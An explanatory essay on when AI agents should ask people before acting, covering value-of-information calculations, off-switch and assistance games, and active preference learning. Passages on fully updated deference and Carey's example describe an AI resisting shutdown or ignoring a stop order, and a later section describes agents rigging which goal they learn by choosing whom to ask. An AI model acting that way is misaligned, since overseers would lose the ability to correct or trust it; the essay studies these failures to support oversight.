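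A reversible default can make a question almost worthless, though most of that benefit depends on someone noticing the mistake. Suppose the agent archives the records and leaves a note. A manager who wanted them deleted reads the note and has the agent delete them, and this late but correct result might be worth 8 instead of 10. The expected value of archiving is then 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so a perfect answer beforehand would add only 0.2. If the manager overlooks the note half the time, and an uncorrected mistake is worth −5, the answer would add 0.85.

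An agent's notes about its assumptions are an imperfect warning of errors. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turn an engineer's brief into a specification for software that designs the shape of a part. In one set-up, the agents noted an assumption for five of the six wrong specifications, but also for 19 of the 41 right ones. An engineer who checked every specification with such a note would have examined 24 to find five wrong ones, and would have missed the sixth.

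Developers already expect agents to use defaults. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, agents should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the world. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database or sending an email, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. For the customer table, this favours archiving records over deleting them even if the two readings are equally likely, because the agent can delete an archived record later but may be unable to restore a deleted one.

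Horvitz also recommends "doing less" when the system is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the right week in the calendar and let the user finish the job. The agent could likewise list the records it considers old without changing any of them.

Preparing versions for several interpretations of a request suits analysis better than action. An agent asked whether trading volume has changed can report both dollars and shares with little more than an extra line, but it cannot both keep and delete a customer's record. Preparing several versions also lets the person see the result of each interpretation before choosing, though only for the interpretations the agent thought of.

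An answer is less useful when an agent asks for it late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* by withholding a detail from agents and supplying it partway through the task. A task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal solved 40%. Agents solved 78% if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% if they learned it at the 30% mark, and 39% at the 70% mark. A missing input, such as which file to use, lost its value more slowly. Agents solved 46% of these tasks if they learned the input early, 36% if they learned it halfway, and 33% if they never did. More of the early work depends on the goal than on an input, so learning the goal late leaves more work to redo.

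Agents that learned the input at the 90% mark solved 25% of tasks, fewer than agents that never learned it. Under the formula, this can't happen, because an agent can always ignore an answer. Real agents may handle late corrections badly, or the result may be chance, since the tasks were short and some groups contained very few.

### Where the rule breaks

The rule depends on the agent's probabilities, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence that "clean up" means archive when 90% would be accurate. If a wrong guess is worth −200, the agent calculates that archiving has an expected value of 7.9 and goes ahead, although the true expected value is −11. It would make the same mistake at any reported confidence above about 95%. Overconfidence also makes the agent underestimate the value of asking, which could correct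 the mistake.

Dong and colleagues found that the models' probability estimates were reasonably accurate in the animal guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis. Their method still matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in the guessing game with the largest penalty per question, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. An agent that followed the rule with accurate probabilities would not lose on average, so inaccurate estimates are the most likely cause.

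Zhang and colleagues adapted the same method and found that their version did not reduce the burden on users. It estimated how much a question would reduce uncertainty about the user's needs, rather than how much it would improve the action. The result is therefore better evidence against using that estimate than against the rule.

A different failure occurs when the manager's intention is missing from the agent's list. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, gives the example of an agent that takes "clean up" to mean dropping rows with missing values. If the manager meant this and the agent considered only archiving or deleting old records, the agent has in effect given the correct reading a probability of zero, so discovering it adds nothing to the calculated value of asking. The agent could reserve some probability for "something else", but it can't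 estimate how well its actions would serve an intention it cannot describe.

Researchers usually avoid this problem by simplifying it. Dong and colleagues fix the possible actions and questions in advance. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* that even the expected reduction in uncertainty is intractable to calculate exactly, because the space of user goals is so large and open-ended. They instead train a model on an approximation, using tasks whose true goals they know.

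Finally, an agent may have no good way to estimate the values. Whether a wrong guess about the customer table is worth −5 or −200 depends on whether a backup exists, whether the law protects the records and who else uses them. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues could declare a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess, but a one-line request contains no such numbers. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the values, or directly set the thresholds for asking and acting. A manager can similarly forbid any deletion without approval, a limit the agent can follow without estimating a probability or a value.

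## Why return a choice the agent could guess correctly?

A ban on deleting records without approval applies even when the agent is almost sure what a hospital manager wants. The value-of-information rule can't justify such a ban for long, because after two years with the same manager, an agent might correctly predict 99 of every 100 answers and would then learn very little by asking.

The manager may also have a right to make the choice. If the hospital's rules leave patient fees to the board, an accurate forecast of the board's vote does not authorise anyone to start charging. Better forecasts don't weaken that right, but the right still needs a justification, since every returned choice takes up someone's time. Much of AI alignment theory avoids relying on this right by modelling agents that defer because they are uncertain.

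### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model in which an agent works toward a person's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a two-player game with identical rewards. The game starts with a random state of the world and a random goal for the person, θ. The person knows θ, but the agent knows only how likely each possible goal is. On every turn, both players see the state, act, observe each other's actions, and receive a reward that depends on θ. The agent therefore has a reason to learn θ, and the person has a reason to help the agent learn it.

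In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If the robot weren't watching, the person would do best to make two paperclips. But a robot that started with no idea of the person's preference would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that understands the hint makes 50 of each, worth 50. Nobody has to program the hint, because it follows from the person and the robot sharing the same reward.

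These games are hard to solve. Early work handled around ten possible goals or fewer, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) handled about 10^400 in a Minecraft-like building environment. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for games where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. For repeated games, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that come close to at least 63% of the best joint policy's reward, and proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same. Most agents in use are language models that don't compute probabilities over goals in this way, so for them the theory mainly clarifies when deferring would be rational.

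### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) reduces the problem to one proposed action. The agent can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. An approval prompt has much the same structure.

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A perfectly informed person would allow the action only when it was good, so waiting for that person's decision has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7, a gain of 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

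If the person wrongly allows or wrongly stops the action with probability *e*, waiting yields 7(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 7 − 13*e*. This falls to 1, the value of acting at once, when *e* is about 0.46. So an agent this unsure should defer even to someone who is wrong 40% of the time, but not to someone who answers at random, since that yields only 0.5.

The result changes quickly as the agent becomes more confident.

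| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect decision | Gain from waiting | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 46% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Once the agent is certain, it gains nothing by waiting for a human, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this in some cases. They argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child can't judge how well it is driving.

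In the table, people are equally likely to err in both directions, however much is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, which favours waiting when the possible harm is large. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. The table also doesn't count the burden of interrupting the person. If that burden is greater than 0.2, an agent that is 99% sure should act.

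### When each side knows something different

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version its deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely.

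| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks but cannot describe the code, the person should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average of 1. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. Always asking therefore does worse here, even when the person is perfectly rational.

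That loss comes from asking without giving the person enough information. If the agent also tells the person which code it has, the person can approve exactly the two good combinations, and the average is 2. But the average is also 2 if the person tells the agent the version and lets the agent decide. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. So when both sides can share everything they have observed, the model gives no reason to prefer a human decision. Partial communication has less predictable effects and can even lead an optimal agent to defer less often.

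### An agent that has learned enough

Uncertainty can run out, which leads to the objection in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The article describes an agent that considers three goals equally likely and starts to pursue one of them. When its programmers move to shut it down, it infers that this goal was wrong. It could pursue a compromise between the other two, or accept the shutdown and let people pursue the right one. If the compromise serves both goals badly, shutdown looks better. But the agent could also stay on, watch people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it expects to pursue it better than people would, it has a reason to resist shutdown even while it is still uncertain.

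Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that staying switched on to observe is an action. Unless observing is sure to be harmless, the agent may be uncertain whether people would allow it, and the original argument for waiting applies again. He also argued that the agent would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had ruled out the true one from the start, and that if its final goal differed from the true one by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value.

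Yudkowsky answered that the agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen before it is certain. If its rule for inferring goals is faulty, it may have a badly wrong goal by then and have no reason to accept correction. Astral Codex Ten identifies the crux as whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. If it couldn't, losing deference would do little harm, because the agent would do what people wanted anyway. But designers can't safely assume that their rule for inferring goals has no errors.

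Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single error can remove the incentive to defer. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct. The agent's formula for value has a 10% chance of containing a plus sign where it needs a minus, which makes the agent value the −50 outcome at 54. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person recommends, even if told to stop. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than all the other cases can add.

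Carey then considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to stop when told. The person recommends the safe action and tells the agent to stop if it takes the risky one. This yields 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.9. The rule helps because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of value. It fails if the agent can avoid the situation where the person can stop it.

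Shah and colleagues made a broader case for assistance games in 2020. As Garber and colleagues summarise it, an assistance agent learns what a person wants and acts on it within a single policy, so it can learn by asking questions as it works. Methods that learn a reward first and then train an agent to pursue it lack this advantage. This is a good reason to expect an uncertain agent to ask useful questions, but it doesn't solve the problem of Carey's faulty agent, which draws the wrong conclusion from a truthful answer.

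### The right to decide

Contract theory offers a reason to return choices that does not depend on the agent's uncertainty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an agent's instructions to a contract that cannot cover every circumstance. Even a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, or because working out every term would take too much effort. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more.

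An agent should treat a deliberate gap in its instructions differently from an oversight. Suppose the manager has left fees out of the instructions because the board will discuss them next month. The agent may correctly predict what the manager would say today, but the manager is waiting to hear the board's arguments. If the agent fills the gap now, it makes a decision that the manager had postponed.

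Prediction may also fail because the person has no settled preference to predict. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a person who learns what they want from the results of their own choices, and warns that methods which treat those choices as near-optimal can fail. The hospital manager, too, might have to try charging a fee before having a view on it. Returning the choice also preserves accountability, since the board can hardly ask a manager to defend a decision that an agent made by predicting what the manager would choose.

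Treating the choice as the manager's by right protects it from errors in the agent's estimates, though the agent will ask some unnecessary questions. A sceptic could object that accountability and room for second thoughts are benefits a good agent would include in its calculation. That may be true of an agent with accurate values, but whether the manager kept the decision would then depend on the agent's estimate, and Carey's example shows what can happen if that estimate is wrong.

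The manager also should not insist on filling every gap in the instructions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that law and culture supply many of a contract's unstated terms, and they want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in the same way. For example, the agent should know not to insult patients in its letters, and asking about it would waste the manager's time.

### Formal and real authority

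The right to decide doesn't guarantee control over the result. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one to a superior. If the superior also understands the projects, she chooses the one she prefers. Otherwise, she approves the recommendation, because it probably serves her interests to some extent and an uninformed choice could be much worse.

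Let *B* be the value of the superior's best project, *E* the probability that she understands the options, and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. If the subordinate's favourite gives her a fraction *α* of *B* on average, then before the effort of learning about the projects she expects

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Suppose *B* is 10, *α* is 0.6 and an agent understands the options 90% of the time. If the manager understands half the choices, the manager's expected value is 5 + 2.7 = 7.7, and the agent decides 45% of all choices by its own preference. If an overworked manager understands only one choice in ten, the expected value falls to about 5.9 and the agent's share rises to 81%, although the manager's formal authority is unchanged.

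An uninformed manager does best by approving the recommendation, so telling managers to take their role more seriously wouldn't help unless they also learned more. An agent that returns a choice should therefore include what the manager needs to judge it, such as the options the agent rejected and the patients each would affect. Aghion and Tirole also find that subordinates with formal authority look harder for good projects because nobody can overrule them. AI agents presumably don't need that encouragement, so companies have one less reason to give them the final say.

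### Choices an agent should always return

A fixed rule for returning choices to a person makes most sense where a correct guess by the agent would still leave something missing. Four criteria for identifying these choices are plausible, but some are stronger than others.

Irreversibility is the easiest reason to defend for returning a choice when the agent is uncertain what its superior wants. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an agent that will learn its true objective only later. It does best by balancing the reward it can get now against its ability to achieve a range of future tasks. This argument depends on the agent's uncertainty, so it weakens as the agent's predictions improve. But an irreversible act also removes the superior's power to reverse the decision, and that power is part of her formal authority even when she usually approves. Taken literally, the criterion is too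 broad because it covers every email the agent sends, so it needs a threshold for how much harm would be permanent.

When a choice affects third parties, the user may be the wrong person to ask. The manager can accept a longer working day for themselves, but may have no right to accept a fee on behalf of patients. A rule that the agent must ask the user would still leave the choice about the fee to the manager. Effects on third parties are also a broad criterion for returning a choice, because almost everything a hospital does affects patients. The criterion works better when it is limited to specified burdens, such as charges or loss of treatment.

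Conflicts of values can remain even when the agent knows what everyone wants. Suppose a fee is worth 10 to the hospital and −3 to each of three patients. The total is 1, so an agent that adds up gains and losses would charge the fee, while one that gives priority to the worst-off would not. More information about preferences doesn't settle which rule to use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make the same point about whole societies, where people have to judge collectively which values to pursue. Asking everyone affected can also cause problems. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) warns that people may misrepresent their preferences to influence an agent that serves several of them.

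Changes to the goal perhaps belong on the list most clearly. In the basic assistance game θ never changes, so the model has no rule for who may replace θ. An agent that switches from reducing missed appointments to finding patients' new addresses might be serving the manager's original purpose better, or it might have adopted another one. The agent can offer evidence for the change, but if it could also approve it, the manager's original choice would do little to limit the agent.

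Even a well-chosen list can weaken oversight if it is too long. Suppose the manager has time to understand four choices a week. If the list has five, each has an 80% chance of a proper decision. If it has 40 and the manager spreads the same attention evenly, each has a 10% chance, and the agent's preference determines most of the rest. A fee for patients would then get less scrutiny because dozens of harmless choices were listed with it. Asking too often can also worsen results, as in the file-deletion example, where always asking lowered the average from 1.75 to 1.

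Wording the list is difficult too, because a list of reserved choices is itself an incomplete contract. Broad categories such as "conflicts of values" leave the agent to judge what belongs in them, and the list was meant to avoid relying on its judgement. Narrow rules leave loopholes. For example, a ban on deleting records might not stop an agent from moving them to storage that erases everything after 30 days.

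Aghion and Tirole note that company directors have wide powers, while shareholders keep formal authority over a short list of matters such as mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. People can usually recognise these events without guessing what shareholders want. A hospital's list for its agent might cover erasing records that have no backup, charging patients, and replacing the measure of success. The value-of-information rule would govern everything else. The agent should have no power to make exceptions to the list, because an agent with a mistaken goal could conclude that an exception was harmless.

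## Which question should the agent ask?

A hospital manager who keeps the decision about how to measure success still has to tell the agent what the measure is, and may have time to answer only a few questions. In active preference learning, a system picks the questions whose answers teach it most about what a person wants. Much of the early work concerned robots. People often find it hard to demonstrate a movement for a robot or to score one numerically, but they can usually say which of two they prefer.

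### From an answer to a new estimate

The system starts with a list of candidate descriptions of what the person wants and gives each a probability. Suppose the hospital's agent has four candidates for the measure of success and gives each a probability of one quarter: fewer missed appointments, a fuller schedule, shorter waits, and better health among the patients who stay away. Robotics researchers usually use a continuous range of candidates. Each candidate is a set of weights on features such as speed and distance from obstacles, and the value of a movement is the weighted sum of its features.

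The system also needs a model of how the person answers, because people make mistakes, especially when two options are almost equally good. Researchers commonly use the logistic choice model. If a candidate gives option A the value *R*(A) and option B the value *R*(B), a person with that aim chooses A with probability

*P*(A) = exp(*R*(A)) / [exp(*R*(A)) + exp(*R*(B))]

If A is worth 2 more than B, the person chooses A about 88% of the time. If A is worth only 0.2 more, this falls to 55%, which is barely better than a coin toss.

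After each answer, the system multiplies every candidate's probability by the probability of getting that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the agent asks whether the clinic's figures or the patients matter more, and expects a correct answer 90% of the time. If the manager says "the patients", shorter waits and better health each rise from 25% to 45%, and the other two candidates each fall to 5%. The agent then picks another question.

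### Rules for picking the next question

One simple rule is to ask the question whose answer the system finds hardest to predict. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits:

*H*(*y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) × log₂ *p*(*y*)

Here *y* stands for each possible answer. A yes-or-no question has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely.

A second rule is to remove as many candidates as possible. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this rule to learn how people wanted a simulated car to drive. The candidates formed a continuous range, so the system generated the pair of driving manoeuvres expected to remove the most volume from it. It learned faster than systems that chose their questions differently or did not generate new ones.

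But both rules can favour useless questions. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a household robot that wants to know how fast to move and considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres a second equally likely. To split the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres a second, and nobody can tell the difference. Their alternative is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about what the person wants:

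Gain = *H*(*y*) − Σ *p*(*i*) × *H*(*y* given *i*)

The first term is the system's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the person's intention *i* were known, so it measures how unsure the person would be when answering. A good question has an answer that the system can't predict but the person can give with confidence.

The three rules rank questions differently in the hospital example.

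| Question to the manager | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Share of candidates removed, before rescaling | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the clinic's figures or the patients matter more? | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Are shorter waits the aim? | 0.81 | 0.375 | 0.81 |
| Which of these two nearly identical schedules do you prefer? | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Four equally likely candidates carry 2 bits of uncertainty. If the manager always answers the first question correctly, two candidates remain and the uncertainty falls to 1 bit. The second question splits the four candidates three to one. The answer is "no" three times in four, which leaves three candidates and 1.58 bits. Otherwise, one candidate remains and there is no uncertainty. On average, 1.19 bits remain, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

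The manager can answer the third question only at random, whatever their aim. The answer is completely unpredictable, but it halves every candidate's weight. Before rescaling, this looks like removing half the candidates, but rescaling restores the original probabilities. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between identical options always gets the highest possible score for volume removal. The rule worked in practice because the optimisation software usually failed to find such a question and returned a more informative one.

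Mistakes can also change which question is best. If the manager answers the first question wrongly 10% of the time, that question's gain drops from 1 bit to about 0.53 bits. The three-to-one question is then better if the manager can answer it without error.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their information-gain rule against volume removal with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in a random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in the simulations they preferred the behaviour that the system learned from those questions. The researchers acknowledge that the method's main limitation is its reliance on an accurate model of how people choose.

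A large information gain doesn't guarantee a useful answer, however, because the answer may not change what the agent does. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) gives the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate either "Would you relocate?" or "Do you prefer coffee to tea?" Either answer can provide one bit of information, but the first is much more useful to the recruiter.

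Some researchers therefore choose questions by their effect on behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes asking only about differences between candidate accounts of a person's values that would affect the system's behaviour. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) chooses questions by how much worse the result would be if the system followed one candidate account when another was correct. In simulations, this method learned faster than an entropy-based rule and produced easier questions. *APReL* (2021), which describes a software library of rules for choosing questions, points out that regret suits a system that needs to find the best behaviour but doesn't need a full account of the person's values. That is closer to the hospital agent's position, and to the value-of-information rule for deciding whether to ask.

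### Experiments from 2017 to 2023

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early large test of training agents from human comparisons. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that better fitted a short description of the task. The system learned a score from their choices and trained an agent to maximise it. In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the task's true score. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents learned substantially on most of seven Atari games, though they often fell short of agents trained on the true score.

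The researchers chose the comparisons by training three predictors of the person's answers, generating ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showing people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most. In principle, disagreement is a better criterion than uncertainty, because predictors that all give each answer even odds are uncertain but do not disagree. But when the researchers tested the rule with simulated answers, it did worse than random selection on some tasks. They called it crude and wrote that, ideally, comparisons would be chosen by the expected value of information. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) later found no benefit over random selection when the predictors were language models. On one artificial dataset, these predictors were only slightly more accurate where they agreed than where they disagreed, so their disagreement was a poor guide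 to what they still had to learn.

The timing of questions mattered too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early clips couldn't include behaviour that the agent had not yet developed.

In these experiments, people could only compare options. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 hold a conversation instead. Their study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people liked, when stealing a loaf of bread might be ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some groups open questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for others to judge. The remaining participants wrote a description of their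 preferences or, for the articles, labelled existing examples. After five minutes, GPT-4 used what each person had provided to predict their judgements on new cases.

The conversations led to better final predictions than the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, although the bread experiment was too small to establish a difference. People found the conversations no more demanding than writing, and reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. One participant wrote that addresses must end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". A manager's written measure of success could likewise conflict with how the manager judges a real case.

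GPT-4 was told to ask informative questions but did not calculate how informative they were. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) takes a more formal approach. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model lists four possible actions, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence score.

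The researchers then use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from past cases. They collect about 400 scenarios with known correct actions and check the model's confidence in each one. Ignoring a small correction, if that confidence was at least 0.2 in 85% of the scenarios, the robot keeps every action that scores at least 0.2 in a new case. It acts if only one remains and asks a person if there are several. With scores of 0.45 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would ask.

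A robot arm sorting toy food with a target success rate of 75% completed 74% of its tasks, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. It asked at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. With a simpler threshold that achieved similar success, the arm asked for help at 72% of steps. Across the experiments, the method reduced requests for help by 10% to 24% compared with the alternatives.

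The guarantee covers the share of tasks that the robot completes in new scenarios from the same source as the calibration set. It holds with 99% probability over the choice of calibration set. The model's confidence doesn't need to be accurate, since a robot with a worse model asks for help more often. But the guarantee assumes that people give correct help, that the robot has an accurate text description of the objects, and that its movements succeed. Because the guarantee is an average, the robot could meet the target while failing at most tasks of a rare kind. It also counts all failures equally, whether the robot puts a metal bowl in the microwave or a block on the wrong side of a dish.

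### Language models that calculate before they ask

Since 2025, researchers have combined the flexibility of conversation with explicit rules for selecting questions. In *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes possible answers to the overall problem, discards those that contradict earlier replies, and proposes several questions. The system estimates each question's information gain and asks the one with the highest estimate. Engineers no longer have to write the possible answers or the questions by hand.

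The researchers illustrate the calculation with a game of 20 Questions about a famous man born in the twentieth century. Whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal is hard to predict, with an entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if his identity were known, so asking gains only 0.01 bits. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits. Across different models and subjects, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over simply prompting the model to ask a question. Discarding candidates that contradicted earlier replies was important because the models, including GPT-4o, often proposed them.

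An agent can ask even fewer questions if it knows about other people's preferences. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), the system first learns which preferences tend to occur together. For example, people who want detailed explanations often also want worked examples, so an answer about one provides information about the other. After five questions, the system's responses matched 80.8% of users' preferences, compared with 68.5% for a language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. The preference model had about 12,000 parameters, while the language model had 8 billion.

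Most of the improvement came from the learned relationships between preferences, while choosing questions adaptively saved about one question per conversation. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) also found a benefit from better starting knowledge. It studied two tasks in which one or two relevant features were initially underspecified. A system whose starting probabilities already reflected some evidence about the person's aims (an informed prior) outperformed the standard method by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

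*VISTA* (2026) applies a similar idea to surveys. It picks questions by how much they are expected to reveal about a person's answers to particular later questions, and stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the initial gain. This comes closer to asking only what matters, if the later questions are the right ones.

These results show that a system can now choose useful questions in ordinary language, but they are weaker evidence about busy managers. When Choudhury and colleagues and Bose and colleagues tested their methods on preferences, they used simulated users with fixed profiles. A manager who forms a view while answering has no fixed profile to reveal. Asking can also make the result worse. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences produced a response that suited the user less well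 than a generic one.

### A wish outside the list

Whoever lists the candidate aims has already done part of the problem formulation. An aim missing from the list, like the unlisted meaning of "clean up the customer table", effectively has a probability of zero, and no answer can raise that probability unless the system can add to its list.

Suppose the manager wants fewer appointments, because many of them could be phone calls. None of the agent's four candidate aims matches this. The agent asks whether the clinic's figures or the patients matter more, and the manager picks the patients. It then asks about waits or health, and the manager picks waits. If the agent treats these answers as fully reliable, it is now certain that the aim is shorter waits. By the agent's calculation, each question gained a full bit of information, and the manager answered both sincerely. If later answers fit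 badly with shorter waits, an agent that allows for errors may attribute them to carelessness.

Selecting questions carefully can make this problem worse. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) simulated people whose moral preferences did not fit the form the learning system assumed. The greater the mismatch, the worse the selected questions performed relative to random ones. This makes sense because the system selects questions to distinguish between its candidate models of a person's preferences, whereas a random question may happen to reveal something that none of those models covers.

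A list based on data about other people has the same weakness. Bose and colleagues excluded preferences held by fewer than three users and limited their model to the 15 most relevant of the rest. This is reasonable for estimating statistical relationships, but it leaves a person's unusual wishes off the list.

Open questions are a partial remedy. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* warns that restricting a conversation to set questions turns it into a checklist that excludes unanticipated discoveries. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask open questions, people could mention anything, and the fifth option in Ren and colleagues' method lets a person supply an action that the robot did not propose. But the robot offers that option only if it stops to ask, and the choice of language model still influences which topics a conversation explores. The manager could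 say more if the agent simply asked what the four aims leave out. The information gain from that question is hard to calculate, so a system that ranks questions only by information gain might never ask it.

### Steering the answers

An agent that picks the questions may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker brings a reward of 10, and success as a doctor brings a reward of 1. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a career by choosing which parent to ask.

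A learning process is called riggable if the agent's actions can change which goal it expects to end up with. It is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right goal and the agent only discovers it by asking questions. For instance, if a child's parents would both give the same answer, it doesn't matter which one the child asks. A process can also fall between the two, if the agent can change the goal in a particular case but not the average outcome.

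The researchers trained agents on a small grid with money to collect for the banker and a stethoscope for the doctor. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. The right goal was whatever the mother would say, but the ordinary agent adopted the answer of the first parent it asked. If it asked nobody, it weighted the two goals equally.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Value by its own reckoning | Value by the right goal | Value for an agent that used the mother's answer |
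|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visit the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Ask the father, who is nearer, and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent wastes four moves on an answer it can already predict, because hearing the answer makes the easier goal official. In the second, it avoids a question because the answer would give it a harder goal. The hospital's agent could have a similar incentive if the finance director would ask for a fuller schedule and the head nurse for healthier patients. If filling slots is easier and the agent's score depends on the goal it adopts, it scores best by consulting the finance director.

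Correct updating removes much of this incentive. Before the agent asks whether the clinic or the patients matter more, it gives each answer a probability of 50%. A reliable answer will change the probability for the clinic to either 100% or 0%, but the average of those equally likely outcomes is still 50%. The agent therefore can't expect to move its estimate in a chosen direction just by asking.

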